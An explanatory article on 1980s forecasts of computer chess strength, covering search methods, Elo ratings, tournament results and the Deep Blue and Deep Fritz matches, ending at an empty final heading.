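# Computer chess forecasts of the 1980s: what they said, how people reacted and what came true

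## How chess programs play and how their strength is measured

Computer chess, the design of machines and programs that play chess, is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the basic method in 1950, and by the end of that decade a program was playing complete games. By the early 1980s the best programs could beat most amateurs and some masters. Programmers, chess masters and journalists disagreed about whether and when a machine would beat the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in May 1997, so their predictions can now be checked. Following their argument requires knowing roughly how a program picks a move and what a chess rating means.

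### How a program chooses a move

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position with its own legal replies. Programmers call these branching possibilities the game tree and measure its depth in plies. A ply is one move by one side, so a move by White and a reply by Black make two plies.

A computer could in principle find a perfect move by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon (1950) calculated in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that this would take far too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10^120 possibilities. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

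A real program therefore stops after a few plies and uses an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead, to estimate who stands better. Shannon's sample formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. The king counted 200, so that losing it outweighed everything else. The formula took off half a point for each pawn with certain structural weaknesses and added a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The final score was White's total minus Black's. Shannon offered the smaller weights as rough guesses, and programmers have adjusted such weights ever since.

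The opponent chooses every second move, so the program may not be able to reach the highest score in the tree. It allows for this with a procedure called minimax. The program works back from the ends of the tree, taking the lowest score where the opponent is to move and the highest where it is to move. Here is a tree two plies deep, with three possible moves and three replies to each. High numbers are good for the program.

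| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The program plays move C because it guarantees at least 4. Move B could lead to 9, the best number in the table, but a sensible opponent would answer B with the first reply and leave the program with 2.

Minimax needs all nine scores, but alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with fewer. Suppose the program takes the moves in order and finds that A is worth 3. It then scores the first reply to B and gets 2. B can be worth no more than 2, since the opponent can choose that reply, and A guarantees 3. The other two replies to B cannot change the decision, so the program skips them. (Regan explains the cut-off with the same two numbers in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.) The program must still score all three replies to C, which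 makes seven scores in all.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with C, it would have been guaranteed a 4, and one reply each would have been enough to dismiss A and B, for a total of five scores. *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) says that in the best case alpha-beta visits about the square root of the number of positions that plain minimax would visit, which lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time. The best case requires trying the best move first in every position, and programmers worked hard to guess which move that was.

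Marsland (1986) explained to general readers in *Chess by Computer* that, with about forty moves available at each turn, a search six plies deep leads to 40^6 positions, or about four billion. Pruning removed most of them but left at least a million, which could still be too many for the three minutes a program usually had. Regan estimates that good cut-offs alone reduce the effective number of branches at each ply from 30 or 40 to about six. By that estimate, a program needed a computer about six times as fast to search one ply deeper.

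Stopping at a fixed depth also causes errors. If the last ply is a queen taking a queen, the formula credits one side with an extra queen that it will lose on the next move. Shannon proposed scoring only quiet positions to avoid this problem, and later programs played out the captures before applying the formula.

A related fault, the horizon effect, was harder to cure. Marsland gives a 1979 example involving Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon developed at Bell Laboratories. Belle, playing White, was winning easily against a program called Chaos when Belle's search found that Black was threatening to promote a pawn, which would cost White a bishop. The threat was harmless, because Black would not have had enough pieces left to win. Belle gave away a pawn anyway, because this pushed the promotion just beyond the last ply it could examine, and the game ended in a draw.

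### Brute force or selection

Shannon described two ways of searching the tree. Type A, later called brute-force search, examines every legal line to a fixed depth. Type B, or selective search, uses chess knowledge to pick out promising moves and follows only those, to a greater depth. A program with alpha-beta pruning still counts as brute-force because it skips only lines that provably cannot affect the result of the search, whereas a selective program discards moves on a judgement that may be wrong.

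Shannon expected type A to be both slow and weak. Searching three moves ahead for each side would require about a billion evaluations. Even at one microsecond each, which was very optimistic for 1950, a move would take over 16 minutes. Human masters considered far fewer positions. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud while studying a position, and in one experiment the master considered 44 positions in total. Shannon's type B program would likewise examine fewer positions, by giving priority to checks, captures and threats.

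The choice divided programmers because it was partly a choice about the purpose of the work. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes the dispute as one over whether an intelligent machine had to reproduce human thinking or only had to get the results. Researchers who wanted to reproduce human thinking had taken up chess because it seemed to require thought, and a program that won by searching through millions of bad moves taught them little about that. Ensmenger places Shannon in this group. This is mostly fair, though Shannon also wrote that a program should suit the computer's strengths and so rely on calculation more than people do.

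Most early programs searched selectively and played badly, which Marsland and Björnsson attribute to their discarding good moves along with bad ones. The best-known switch to searching every move came in 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University rewrote their program, Chess, which had won the first three North American computer championships with a selective search and continued to win after the rewrite. According to their account, reproduced in Chessprogramming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they had grown deeply dissatisfied with the routine that picked out plausible moves and replaced it with a search of every move, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

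Brute force also had practical advantages, according to Ensmenger. It was easy to program, tolerated mistakes and tinkering, and improved whenever someone built a faster computer. Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, switched to brute force too. Marsland (1987) writes in *Searching for Chess* that it began as a selective program, but the time it saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk, and a faster machine made discarding them unnecessary.

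Some researchers were still working on selective search in the 1980s, so Ensmenger overstates the change in writing that programmers had almost completely abandoned it after the early 1970s. In a 1986 article, Marsland mentioned continuing work on reliable selective methods and on programs that could pursue a plan. In a paper written just before the 1997 match, Marsland and Björnsson still argued that further major improvements would have to come from chess knowledge, since each extra ply was worth less than the one before.

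Forecasts depended on whether speed alone was enough. If it was, forecasters could estimate how deep a program had to search to match the champion, and then when computers would be fast enough to do it. If programs needed knowledge that nobody yet knew how to write down, the date depended on discoveries, and forecasters could not predict it from hardware trends.

### The Elo rating

Chess already had a scale on which to measure the programs. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for human players, and the US Chess Federation (USCF) adopted it in 1960, as ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* recounts. The international federation, FIDE, later took it up for its own list. Each player has a number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts the score between them:

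expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. An expected score of 0.76 therefore means 7.6 points from ten games, from any mix of wins and draws, rather than a 76% chance of winning a given game. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less, so a program could earn a rating by entering tournaments against people.

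If a player is rated 200 points above the opponent, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76. The stronger player should therefore take about 76% of the points and the weaker about 24%. The official FIDE (2023) table gives the same figures.

Belle had a US rating of 2203 in September 1983. Against a player rated 2800, a level that Kasparov was the first person to pass, the gap is 597 points and the exponent is about 1.49. Ten to that power is about 31, so Belle's expected score is about 1/32, or roughly 0.03. Belle could expect three points from a hundred games, for example six draws and 94 losses. FIDE's table gives 2% for a gap of this size. The figures differ because the formula only approximates the table, as FIDE acknowledges on an older handbook page, *Some comments on the Rating system*.

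Regan gives a rating of 2200 as the usual threshold for a master, 2400 as the requirement for international master and 2500 for grandmaster, the highest title. Belle had therefore only just become a master in 1983, and was some 300 points short of grandmaster.

Machine ratings from the period are only a rough guide to strength. The US and international lists drifted apart over the years, so subtracting a US rating of 2203 from an international rating of 2800 gives only an approximate gap. The ratings also rested on a small number of games, so a few lucky results could change them a lot. The USCF treats a rating based on 25 games or fewer as provisional, and Regan counts at most a dozen games for any major version of a machine in the notable contests with people under standard tournament conditions.

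### What counts as outstripping people

"Machines will outstrip people at chess" sounds like one forecast, but a forecaster could have meant any of several events. The event that decides whether a forecast came true is its resolution criterion, and four of them recur in the arguments of the 1980s:

- a machine wins one game against the world champion
- a machine wins a match against the world champion
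- a machine holds a higher rating than any human player
- a machine wins reliably against everyone, the champion included.

A machine weaker than the champion can be far more likely to win at least one game of a match than to win the match. A machine rated 200 points below the champion has an expected score of 0.24 per game. If no game ends in a draw, it has about an 81% chance of winning at least one game in a six-game match and about a 3% chance of winning the match. Draws would lower both figures. A prediction that this machine would "beat the champion" would probably be right if one game were enough, but almost certainly wrong if it had to win the match.

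A higher rating does not guarantee a win. A machine rated 50 points above the champion would score only 57% on average and could easily lose a short match. Even a player rated 400 points below an opponent would score about one point in every eleven games.

A program's win in a five-minute game is much weaker evidence of its strength than a win at tournament speed, where people have time to check their calculations. If the program runs on a supercomputer, its win also does not show when a program on an ordinary computer will do the same.

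Forecasters and sponsors did not all use the same criterion. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be world champion. David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, a definite test but a much easier one than winning the championship. Edward Fredkin, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, endowed a prize that Marsland describes as having three levels: $5,000 for a program that reached a US master rating, $10,000 for the first grandmaster program and $100,000 for one that became world champion. Marsland asked when a computer would be the "unassailed expert" on chess. That is close to the fourth criterion, which a machine could fail to meet even if it beat the champion in a match.

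### Timeline, 1970 to 2006

The dates and scores below come mainly from Marsland and Regan.

- 1970: Monroe Newborn organises a computer chess competition in New York with eight entrants, the first of the annual North American championships.
- 1974: Kaissa, a program from Moscow, wins the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm.
- 1978: Levy beats Chess 4.7, a later version of the Northwestern program, by 4½ to 1½ and wins the bet.
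- 1983: Belle earns a US master rating and its developers collect the first Fredkin award.
- 1988: Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, beats the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game.
- 1989: Kasparov beats Deep Thought 2–0.
- 1997: Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, beats Kasparov 3½–2½.
- 2006: Deep Fritz, a program running on a desktop computer, beats the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

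## What the tournaments of the 1980s showed

Forecasters in the 1980s could consult the public results of two kinds of tournament. Programs played each other every year, and a few also entered human tournaments and earned ratings. The machine tournaments decided which program held the title, but the games against people better showed how much weaker the programs were than the world champion.

### The championships between machines

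The World Computer Chess Championship took place every three years and the North American championship every year. Both used the Swiss system, which eliminates nobody and pairs players with similar scores in each round. The North American events ran at the pace of serious human play. *ACM ComputerChessWall*, a history of those events, gives the time limit as two hours for the first 40 moves and one hour for every 20 after that, so a game could last eight hours.

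Most of the computers were too big to bring to the tournament, so in New York in 1983 the programmers sat at small terminals connected to their machines by telephone. The organisers paid $45,000 in phone bills, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where one of Cray Blitz's three programmers worked. Each team could stop its clock for up to 30 minutes a round if a line dropped or a computer crashed.

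| Championship | Programs | Rounds | Winner | Winner's hardware | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linz, September 1980 | 18 | 4 | Belle | Small DEC computer with special chess circuits | 3½, then a playoff |
| New York, October 1983 | 22 | 5 | Cray Blitz | Cray X-MP supercomputer | 4½ |
| Cologne, June 1986 | 22 | 5 | Cray Blitz | Cray X-MP supercomputer | 4, on tie-break |
| Edmonton, May 1989 | 24 | 5 | Deep Thought | Custom-designed chips | 5 |

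Belle and Chaos tied for first in Linz and played one extra game for the title, according to the standings in Game-AI Forum's *3rd World Computer Chess Championship*. Belle easily beat Chaos, which ran on an Amdahl mainframe and was one of the few selective programs left. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland (1991) called this perhaps the best evidence yet that a deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge, but it was only one game. The older champions were already falling behind, with Chess 4.9, the latest Northwestern program, finishing fifth and Kaissa seventh.

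Belle entered the 1983 World Championship in New York as the reigning champion and had also won the last three North American titles. It lost to Cray Blitz and to Nuchess, the successor to the Northwestern program, and finished in a four-way tie for sixth. According to *Albertan Ties for Second in World Championship!?* (Marsland, 1983), both opponents ran on much faster computers and out-searched it. Cray Blitz and Nuchess drew with each other in the fourth round. In the last round Nuchess lost to Bebe, a machine with its own special hardware, and Cray Blitz won the title undefeated.

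The Albertan in Marsland's headline was Awit, his own selective program. In one game at the event, Awit examined about 500 positions per move, while the leading programs tried to examine more than a million. Awit still shared second place, but Marsland did not present this as a success for selective search. Awit had played what chess players call a Swiss gambit, in which an early setback leads to easier opponents, and it never met any of the favourites.

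Cray Blitz won all four of its games at the 1984 North American championship, but that score overstated its superiority. *Blitz Blasts Best* (Marsland, 1984) recounts that Nuchess reached a winning endgame against it in the last round, then traded pieces into a pawn ending that it had misjudged. Had Nuchess won, five programs would have tied for first. A year later in Denver, Cray Blitz lost to both Bebe and Hitech, its first defeats in three years according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Hitech, a new machine from Carnegie Mellon University, took the title.

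At the 1986 World Computer Chess Championship in Cologne, Hitech won its first four games and needed only a draw with Cray Blitz in the last round to take the title. It reached a better position but lost. Four programs tied on 4 points, and Cray Blitz kept its title because its opponents had scored one more point in total than its nearest rival's opponents. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that games in the bottom half of the table therefore helped decide the championship.

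Cray Blitz had been lucky to get that far. In the second round it lost to the program Bobby, and in the fourth its game against Schach 2.7 was still unfinished after seven hours. The arbiter, international master Michael Valvo, studied the position with grandmaster Vlastimil Hort and ruled that Cray Blitz, a pawn ahead, would have won. A draw would have cost it the title. Thirteen years later, Sloan (1999) disputed the ruling in *Did Cray Blitz really have a win?*, arguing that no computer of that era could have found the winning plan. Robert Hyatt, one of Cray Blitz's programmers, replied that everyone involved had agreed the position was won. Hyatt also gave Cray Blitz's speed as about 80,000 positions per second, while another contributor put Bobby's at 400.

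The most surprising entrant in Cologne was Rebel, a Dutch program running on an 8-bit microprocessor. It had a winning position against Bebe in the last round but failed to win. By Marsland's account in *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990), a victory would have made it the first microcomputer to take an open championship. In the American open computer championship later that year, three Rebel entries came 7th, 8th and 15th, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *USOCCC 1986*. Belle won the North American title that year. A list of winners in the *Computer Chess Club Archives* shows Belle running on the same model of host computer in 1986 as in 1981.

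Deep Thought won more convincingly in Edmonton in 1989. It beat Cray Blitz in the fourth round and Hitech in the fifth, despite several programming errors. But Hitech started the last round only half a point behind and would have been champion if it had won. *6th WCCC Edmonton 1989*, on the Chessprogramming wiki, lists the participants' search speeds, which can be compared with their scores.

| Program | Positions per second | Score out of 5 | Opponents' total score |
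|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 1,000,000 | 5 | 13 |
| Bebe | 45,000 | 4 | 12½ |
| Cray Blitz | 100,000 | 3½ | 17½ |
| Hitech | 100,000 | 3½ | 16½ |
| Mephisto X | 2,000 | 3½ | 12 |
| Fidelity X | 10,000 | 3 | 16 |

The speeds are approximate. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) gave Deep Thought's speed that October as 700,000 positions per second. Mephisto, an experimental version of a commercial machine, matched the scores of Hitech and Cray Blitz at a fiftieth of their speed, but it faced much weaker opponents, as the last column shows. It beat Deep Thought at the North American championship in November, so Deep Thought had to share first place with Hitech.

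Upsets like these are to be expected in such short events. A program exactly as strong as its opponents would average 2½ points from five games. If no game is drawn, chance alone will typically move its score by about a point in either direction. An extra point lifts its score from 50% to 70%, which corresponds to a difference of about 150 Elo points. Only a point and a half separated Cray Blitz from Belle in New York. The standings were enough to identify a leading group of programs, but not to rank the programs within it reliably.

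Winning these events was also weak evidence of strength against people. Cray Blitz was world computer champion for six years, yet Hans Berliner, who led the rival Hitech project, wrote in *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master* (1988) that it had never done much on the human rating scale, and blamed its poor chess knowledge. In a later forum thread, *Question about Program called Belle*, Hyatt recalled a rating of about 2250 in 1983, roughly five games short of becoming official. Marsland's table for the 1984 championship listed both Cray Blitz and Belle at 2200. By any of these accounts, a program that dominated other machines was about as strong as an ordinary US master.

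### Ratings earned against people

Berliner's article traces the best machine's US rating back to the 1960s. The final figure in this table comes from the *ACM ComputerChessWall*.

| Date | Machine | US rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | MacHack VI | about 1440 |
| 1970s | Chess, early versions | about 1600 |
| Late 1970s | Chess 4.6 on a CDC Cyber 176 | about 1900 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2203 |
| October 1985 | Hitech | 2233 |
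| December 1985 | Hitech | 2301 |
| July 1986 | Hitech | 2359 |
| July 1988 | Hitech | 2405 |
| November 1988 | Deep Thought | 2550 |

The US Chess Federation gave Belle its master's certificate during the New York championship, where it came sixth. Berliner's article and the championship history both give its rating as 2203, though later accounts put it at 2250 or 2263. Lower-rated human players could still beat it. Dana Mackenzie, who had spent six years in class A, the band below expert, beat Belle in a team tournament soon after it became a master. The gap between their ratings was only about 200 points, so the result was not very surprising.

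Hitech combined special chips built by Carl Ebeling with chess knowledge that Berliner supplied as patterns for the machine to recognise. Its rating rose by 126 points between October 1985 and July 1986, but by only 46 in the next two years. Berliner attributed much of the early rise to opponents who failed to take the machine seriously and threw away winning positions. By 1988 about a third of players were using their right to refuse a game against a computer, and about four-fifths of the rest seemed well prepared. Some told the team they had collected and studied every Hitech game they could find.

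The slowdown was due partly to preparation and partly to the year or so the team had lost rebuilding the pattern recognisers. Berliner credited the gains since then to better knowledge and searching, with no increase in speed, which suggests that faster hardware alone does not explain the decade's progress.

Berliner also broke down Hitech's results from August 1987 to the summer of 1988 by the strength of the opponent:

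| Opponents | Hitech's points | Opponents' points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and below (under 2200) | 15 | 0 |
| Masters (2200–2399) | 14½ | 6½ |
| Senior masters (2400–2499) | 3 | 1 |
| Top 50 US players | 1 | 7 |
| Foreign players | 2½ | 1½ |

Hitech's record against human players was more useful to a forecaster than any of the machine championships. Hitech never dropped a point to anyone below master and scored about 70% against masters, but it scored only one point in eight games against the strongest Americans. The Elo formula predicts that score for a player rated about 340 points below the opposition. Eight games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but Berliner attributed it to the ability of players rated above 2500 to look further ahead than Hitech.

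The grandmaster Sergei Kudrin found a simpler way to beat Hitech. He had won their first two tournament games, and Time's *In Chicago* describes the third. On the twelfth move Kudrin offered a pawn. Hitech took it, which opened up the board for a strong attack, and Kudrin won again. The attack evidently developed too slowly for Hitech's search to detect it in advance.

In July 1988 Hitech achieved its best tournament result up to then, winning the Pennsylvania State Championship outright with 4½ out of 5 and finishing ahead of 45 people, eight of them masters. In the last round it beat Ed Formanek, an international master rated 2485 who needed only a draw to take the title. The result raised Hitech's rating above 2400, the threshold for a US senior master.

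Two months later Hitech became the first machine to defeat a grandmaster in a match, beating Arnold Denker 3½–½ in New York in four games on successive days. The Standard-Examiner said in *Hitech doesn't throw any tantrums on chess plays* (1988) that no computer had ever before won even a game against a grandmaster. Denker, a former US champion, was weaker by then than his grandmaster title suggested. Berliner's *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match* gives his rating as 2410, against Hitech's 2407, and notes that he was playing less actively than when he earned the title. He blundered in the second and third games. The match confirmed that Hitech played at about 2400 or somewhat better, but it did not show how Hitech would do against a grandmaster in current form.

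### Deep Thought at Long Beach

Deep Thought, built by a team of Carnegie Mellon students, began playing in tournaments in May 1988. Its early results were erratic. At the US Open in August it beat Igor Ivanov, one of the strongest international masters in the country, but *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* records that hardware and software faults spoiled its tournament. Deep Thought tied with Denker for eighteenth place.

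Deep Thought then played in the Software Toolworks Championship at Long Beach, California, over the Thanksgiving weekend. The field included Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, and several other grandmasters. Deep Thought scored 6½ out of 8 and shared first place with the grandmaster Tony Miles. In the third round it beat Bent Larsen of Denmark, who became the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's builders, announced the results in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter for AI researchers.

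Larsen was a much stronger opponent than Denker. His international rating was 2560, and by Hsu's account he had been among the world's top ten only a few years before. The Harvard Crimson gave his ranking at the time as 96th. Raymond Keene, a grandmaster and chess columnist, published the game with notes in *Henceforward* (Keene 1988). He thought Larsen should have made a quiet king move on move 27 before attacking. Instead Larsen grew impatient and pushed a pawn on the king's side, leaving a bishop with no square to retreat to. In the complications that followed, Deep Thought twice delayed an obvious capture that would have given Larsen counterplay. Larsen resigned on move 43.

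Judging by Keene's notes, Larsen seems to have lost partly because he chose to compete in calculation with Deep Thought, which examined several hundred thousand positions a second. A grandmaster who had studied its games would have had good reason to keep the position quiet, but few people had yet had the chance because the machine was only six months old.

Sharing first place with a grandmaster was also less demanding than it sounds. The game list in *Deep Thought (Computer)* shows that Deep Thought met only two grandmasters in its eight games, beating Larsen and losing to Walter Browne. Up to then it had played 42 rated games in all, with five wins, two draws and no losses against international masters, and one win and two losses against grandmasters. Hsu attributed the loss to Lev Alburt at the US Open to a program error that threw away a draw.

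### Chess computers for the home

Companies such as Fidelity, Novag and Hegener & Glaser, the maker of Mephisto, sold chess computers to the public and entered experimental versions in the tournaments. In New York in 1983, the Fidelity and Novag entries each scored half the points, about what Marsland would have expected from a strong class B player, rated in the upper 1700s. Two other microprocessor entries, Advance 3.0 and an earlier Mephisto, scored 3 points, the same as Belle, but Belle faced stronger opponents. Belle's opponents scored a total of 17 points, compared with 15 for Advance's and 11½ for Mephisto's, according to Game-AI Forum's *4th World Computer Chess Championship*.

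Marsland's table listed the Fidelity and Novag machines at 1900 by the end of 1984. Chess 4.6 had played at about that level on its mainframe when it won the world title in 1977, so the small machines were about seven years behind. John Nagle, a contributor to AIList Digest, wrote in November 1988 that the best Fidelity machine was just above 2200 on the international scale. Belle, the best research machine of 1983, had reached 2203 that year on the US scale, where ratings ran somewhat higher, so the gap had narrowed to about five years. Ken Thompson, one of Belle's designers, wrote in 1990 that store-bought machines were playing at master level.

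These comparisons need some caution, because a company's experimental entry was not always the machine it sold in shops. Results also depended on the quality of the program as well as the hardware. At the 1985 microcomputer championship, three Mephisto entries on 16-bit and 32-bit processors took the top three places, but Orwell, which ran on a fast 32-bit processor, scored only 3½ out of 8 and finished behind programs on 8-bit chips, as the table in Game-AI Forum's *5th World Microcomputer Chess Championship* shows.

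The small machines kept up remarkably well with the large ones in tournaments. Keene pointed out that, less than two weeks before Long Beach, Deep Thought had only shared first place with a commercial Fidelity model at the North American championship. Such events were too short for this to show that the Fidelity machine was as strong as Deep Thought, but it gave an observer reason to doubt that top-level computer chess would need a supercomputer for long.

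### What a careful observer could have concluded

At the end of 1983 the best programs could beat most tournament players and were at the bottom of the master class. Faster computers had beaten slower ones in the games that decided the New York title, which supported the view that speed improved play. But the programs were hundreds of rating points below the world champion, and none had shown that it could compete with grandmasters. The results did not show whether the methods that had raised programs' ratings from 1900 to 2200 would also raise them to the champion's level.

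At the end of 1986, the sensible estimate was that Hitech was a solid US master and still improving, but that grandmasters were clearly ahead. Its rating alone could have suggested a bolder conclusion, since it showed a gain of more than 150 points on Belle in three years. But many of Hitech's opponents had played carelessly, and Kudrin had beaten it easily. Belle had also become North American champion again with no newer host computer than in 1981, which was another reason to doubt that machines had made a great leap.

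At the end of 1988, Deep Thought had a US rating of 2550, and Hsu put its performance over 25 consecutive games at about 2660. He estimated that US ratings ran 70 to 100 points above international ones, and gave the international rating of Kasparov, the world champion, as 2760. Subtracting 85 points, the midpoint of Hsu's range, puts Deep Thought between about 2465 and 2575 on the international scale, or roughly 185 to 295 points below Kasparov. Under the Elo formula, its expected score against him was between 15% and 26% per game.

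That estimate could have been too high or too low. A performance rating from 25 games is uncertain by roughly 70 points through chance alone. Grandmasters would learn the machine's weaknesses, as Hitech's opponents had, but its builders could also fix the faults that had lost it games. An observer could reasonably have expected a machine of this strength to beat the champion in an occasional game but lose a match. Kasparov's 2–0 victory over Deep Thought in October 1989 was consistent with that expectation.

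## When machines passed the best human players

Kasparov beat Deep Thought twice in October 1989 and did not lose to a machine at tournament speed until February 1996. Anatoly Karpov, the previous world champion, also beat Deep Thought in an exhibition game at Harvard University in 1990. Every event that a forecaster of the 1980s might have counted as machines passing the best human players happened between 1996 and 2006, so a forecast could be nearly right by one criterion and ten years off by another.

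Machines caught up sooner in fast games. In 1994 a program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a London tournament with 25 minutes per player, then lost to Viswanathan Anand. Laight (1999), in *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?*, recalled that the program had run on an ordinary Pentium computer.

Programs still did less well in slower games. In 1998 Anand, then second in the world, played eight games against Rebel 10, a later version of the Dutch program that had nearly won in Cologne. Rebel won the four five-minute games 3–1 and the two fifteen-minute games 1½–½, but Anand won the two games at tournament speed 1½–½. Two games prove little, but the results are consistent with people gaining more than programs do from extra time.

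### Deep Blue's two matches

IBM hired three of Deep Thought's builders around the time of the 1989 defeat. Chabris recounts in *The Last Human Champion?* that they planned to have a much faster machine ready for Kasparov by 1992, but it took them until 1996.

Deep Blue applied Deep Thought's approach on a larger scale. An IBM supercomputer with 30 processors divided up the search and passed parts of it to 480 chess chips designed by Feng-hsiung Hsu. The chips generated legal moves and scored positions in hardware, which was much faster than using software. The 1997 version examined about 200 million positions a second, between 200 and 300 times as many as Deep Thought in 1989. The team's manager, C.-J. Tan, told Horgan in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the 1996 machine looked at every move to a depth of 12 plies and followed some lines further. Deep Blue therefore relied mainly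 on brute force, but it also contained a good deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 parts, and the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped tune it.

The first match took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, over six games with two hours for the first 40 moves. Deep Blue was barely finished, and Chabris writes that about two weeks beforehand the program still tended to fail about once every four hours. But it won the first game, on 10 February, the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer at tournament speed. Deep Blue gave up a pawn to break up Kasparov's pawns, then took more pawns while he attacked its king, and his attack failed.

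Kasparov won the second game and drew the next two. In the fifth he offered a draw on move 23. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov, but the IBM team declined because they wanted to learn more about the machine, and Deep Blue lost. Kasparov won the sixth game easily and took the match 4–2. Hsu told Horgan three weeks later that there was always an element of chance and that even the same machine might win next time.

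IBM doubled Deep Blue's speed for the rematch, held in New York from 3 to 11 May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were drawn. In the sixth he chose an opening that allowed a well-known knight sacrifice, because he thought a machine would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue made the sacrifice, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3½–2½.

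Deep Blue's one-point win over Kasparov in their six-game match in 1997 is weak evidence that it was the stronger player. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Kasparov also scored 6½ points to Deep Blue's 5½ over their two matches, although the machine was faster in the second. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) therefore does not treat the 1997 result as proof that Deep Blue was stronger overall.

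### The dispute over 1997

Kasparov objected to the conditions as well as the result. IBM had refused to let him see Deep Blue's other games, while its team could study hundreds of his. He had to prepare by playing against commercial programs, which was a serious handicap. Hitech's opponents, by contrast, had been able to study its games.

Kasparov also suspected that a strong human player had helped the machine in the second game. Deep Blue had passed up a chance to win two pawns and instead made a quiet bishop move that left him without counterplay. He and many others thought this too subtle for a computer. IBM denied cheating and said that people had intervened only between games, when the rules allowed the team to modify the program. The company at first refused his request for the machine's logs but later published them on the internet. It also turned down a rematch.

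Nobody has produced evidence that a human helped Deep Blue. Near the end of the second game, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square, which would have allowed Kasparov to force a draw by repeated checks, but he missed this and resigned. The mistake counts slightly against human help, though a human helper could have missed the draw too. In 2016 Kasparov said that his research for a book had raised his opinion of the Deep Blue team and lowered his opinion of the play on both sides.

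Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997 in a match under rules that both sides had accepted, so 1997 remains the date even though the complaint about preparation is fair. The next such win came in 2006, which would be the date for anyone who rejects the 1997 result.

### The matches from 2002 to 2006

After 1997 the challengers were mostly commercial programs on computers that anyone could buy. The table gives the human player's score first.

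| Date | Human player | Machine | Score | Machine's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 4–2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| May 1997 | Kasparov | Deep Blue | 2½–3½ | 2, 3, 1 |
| October 2002 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 | 2, 4, 2 |
| January–February 2003 | Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 | 1, 4, 1 |
| November 2003 | Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 | 1, 2, 1 |
| June 2005 | Adams | Hydra | ½–5½ | 5, 1, 0 |
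| November–December 2006 | Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 2–4 | 2, 4, 0 |

Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002 on much better terms than Kasparov had in New York. The programmers stopped changing the program before the match and gave him a copy to practise against for several months. If a game went past 56 moves, he could adjourn it and analyse the position overnight with the program. He won two of the first three games with patient play that created long-term threats beyond the reach of the program's search. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after an unsound sacrifice, and the match was drawn.

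Kasparov, by then a former champion, also drew both his matches in 2003. One was against Deep Junior, which examined only about three million positions a second, less than a fiftieth of Deep Blue's speed. In the last game of that match, Kasparov offered a draw from a decent position and said afterwards that he had feared blundering. These three matches suggest that the best commercial programs were roughly level with the two strongest players in the world, at least when those players had time to prepare.

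The results soon became one-sided. In October 2004 three machines beat a team of three grandmasters 8½–3½ in Bilbao, and one of the machines, Fritz, ran on a laptop. In June 2005 Hydra, a special machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams of England, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5½–½. If the two had been equally strong and each game had a 50% chance of being drawn, Adams would have lost this badly only about once in 300 matches. In November 2005 machines beat three former FIDE world champions 8–4. One of the former champions, Ruslan Ponomariov, beat Fritz on 21 November, the last known win by a person against a leading program under normal tournament conditions.

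Deep Fritz played Kramnik again in Bonn in late 2006, on a computer with two Intel processors, and won 4–2. Kramnik again had a copy of the program for practice. He overlooked a checkmate in one move from an even position in the second game, and lost the sixth after choosing a sharper opening to try to level the match. A player of equal strength would score 4–2 or better about one time in five, so this result alone is weak evidence that the program was stronger. But across the four events from 2004 to 2006, machines scored 26 points in 36 games, and people won only two games.

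### The Swedish rating list

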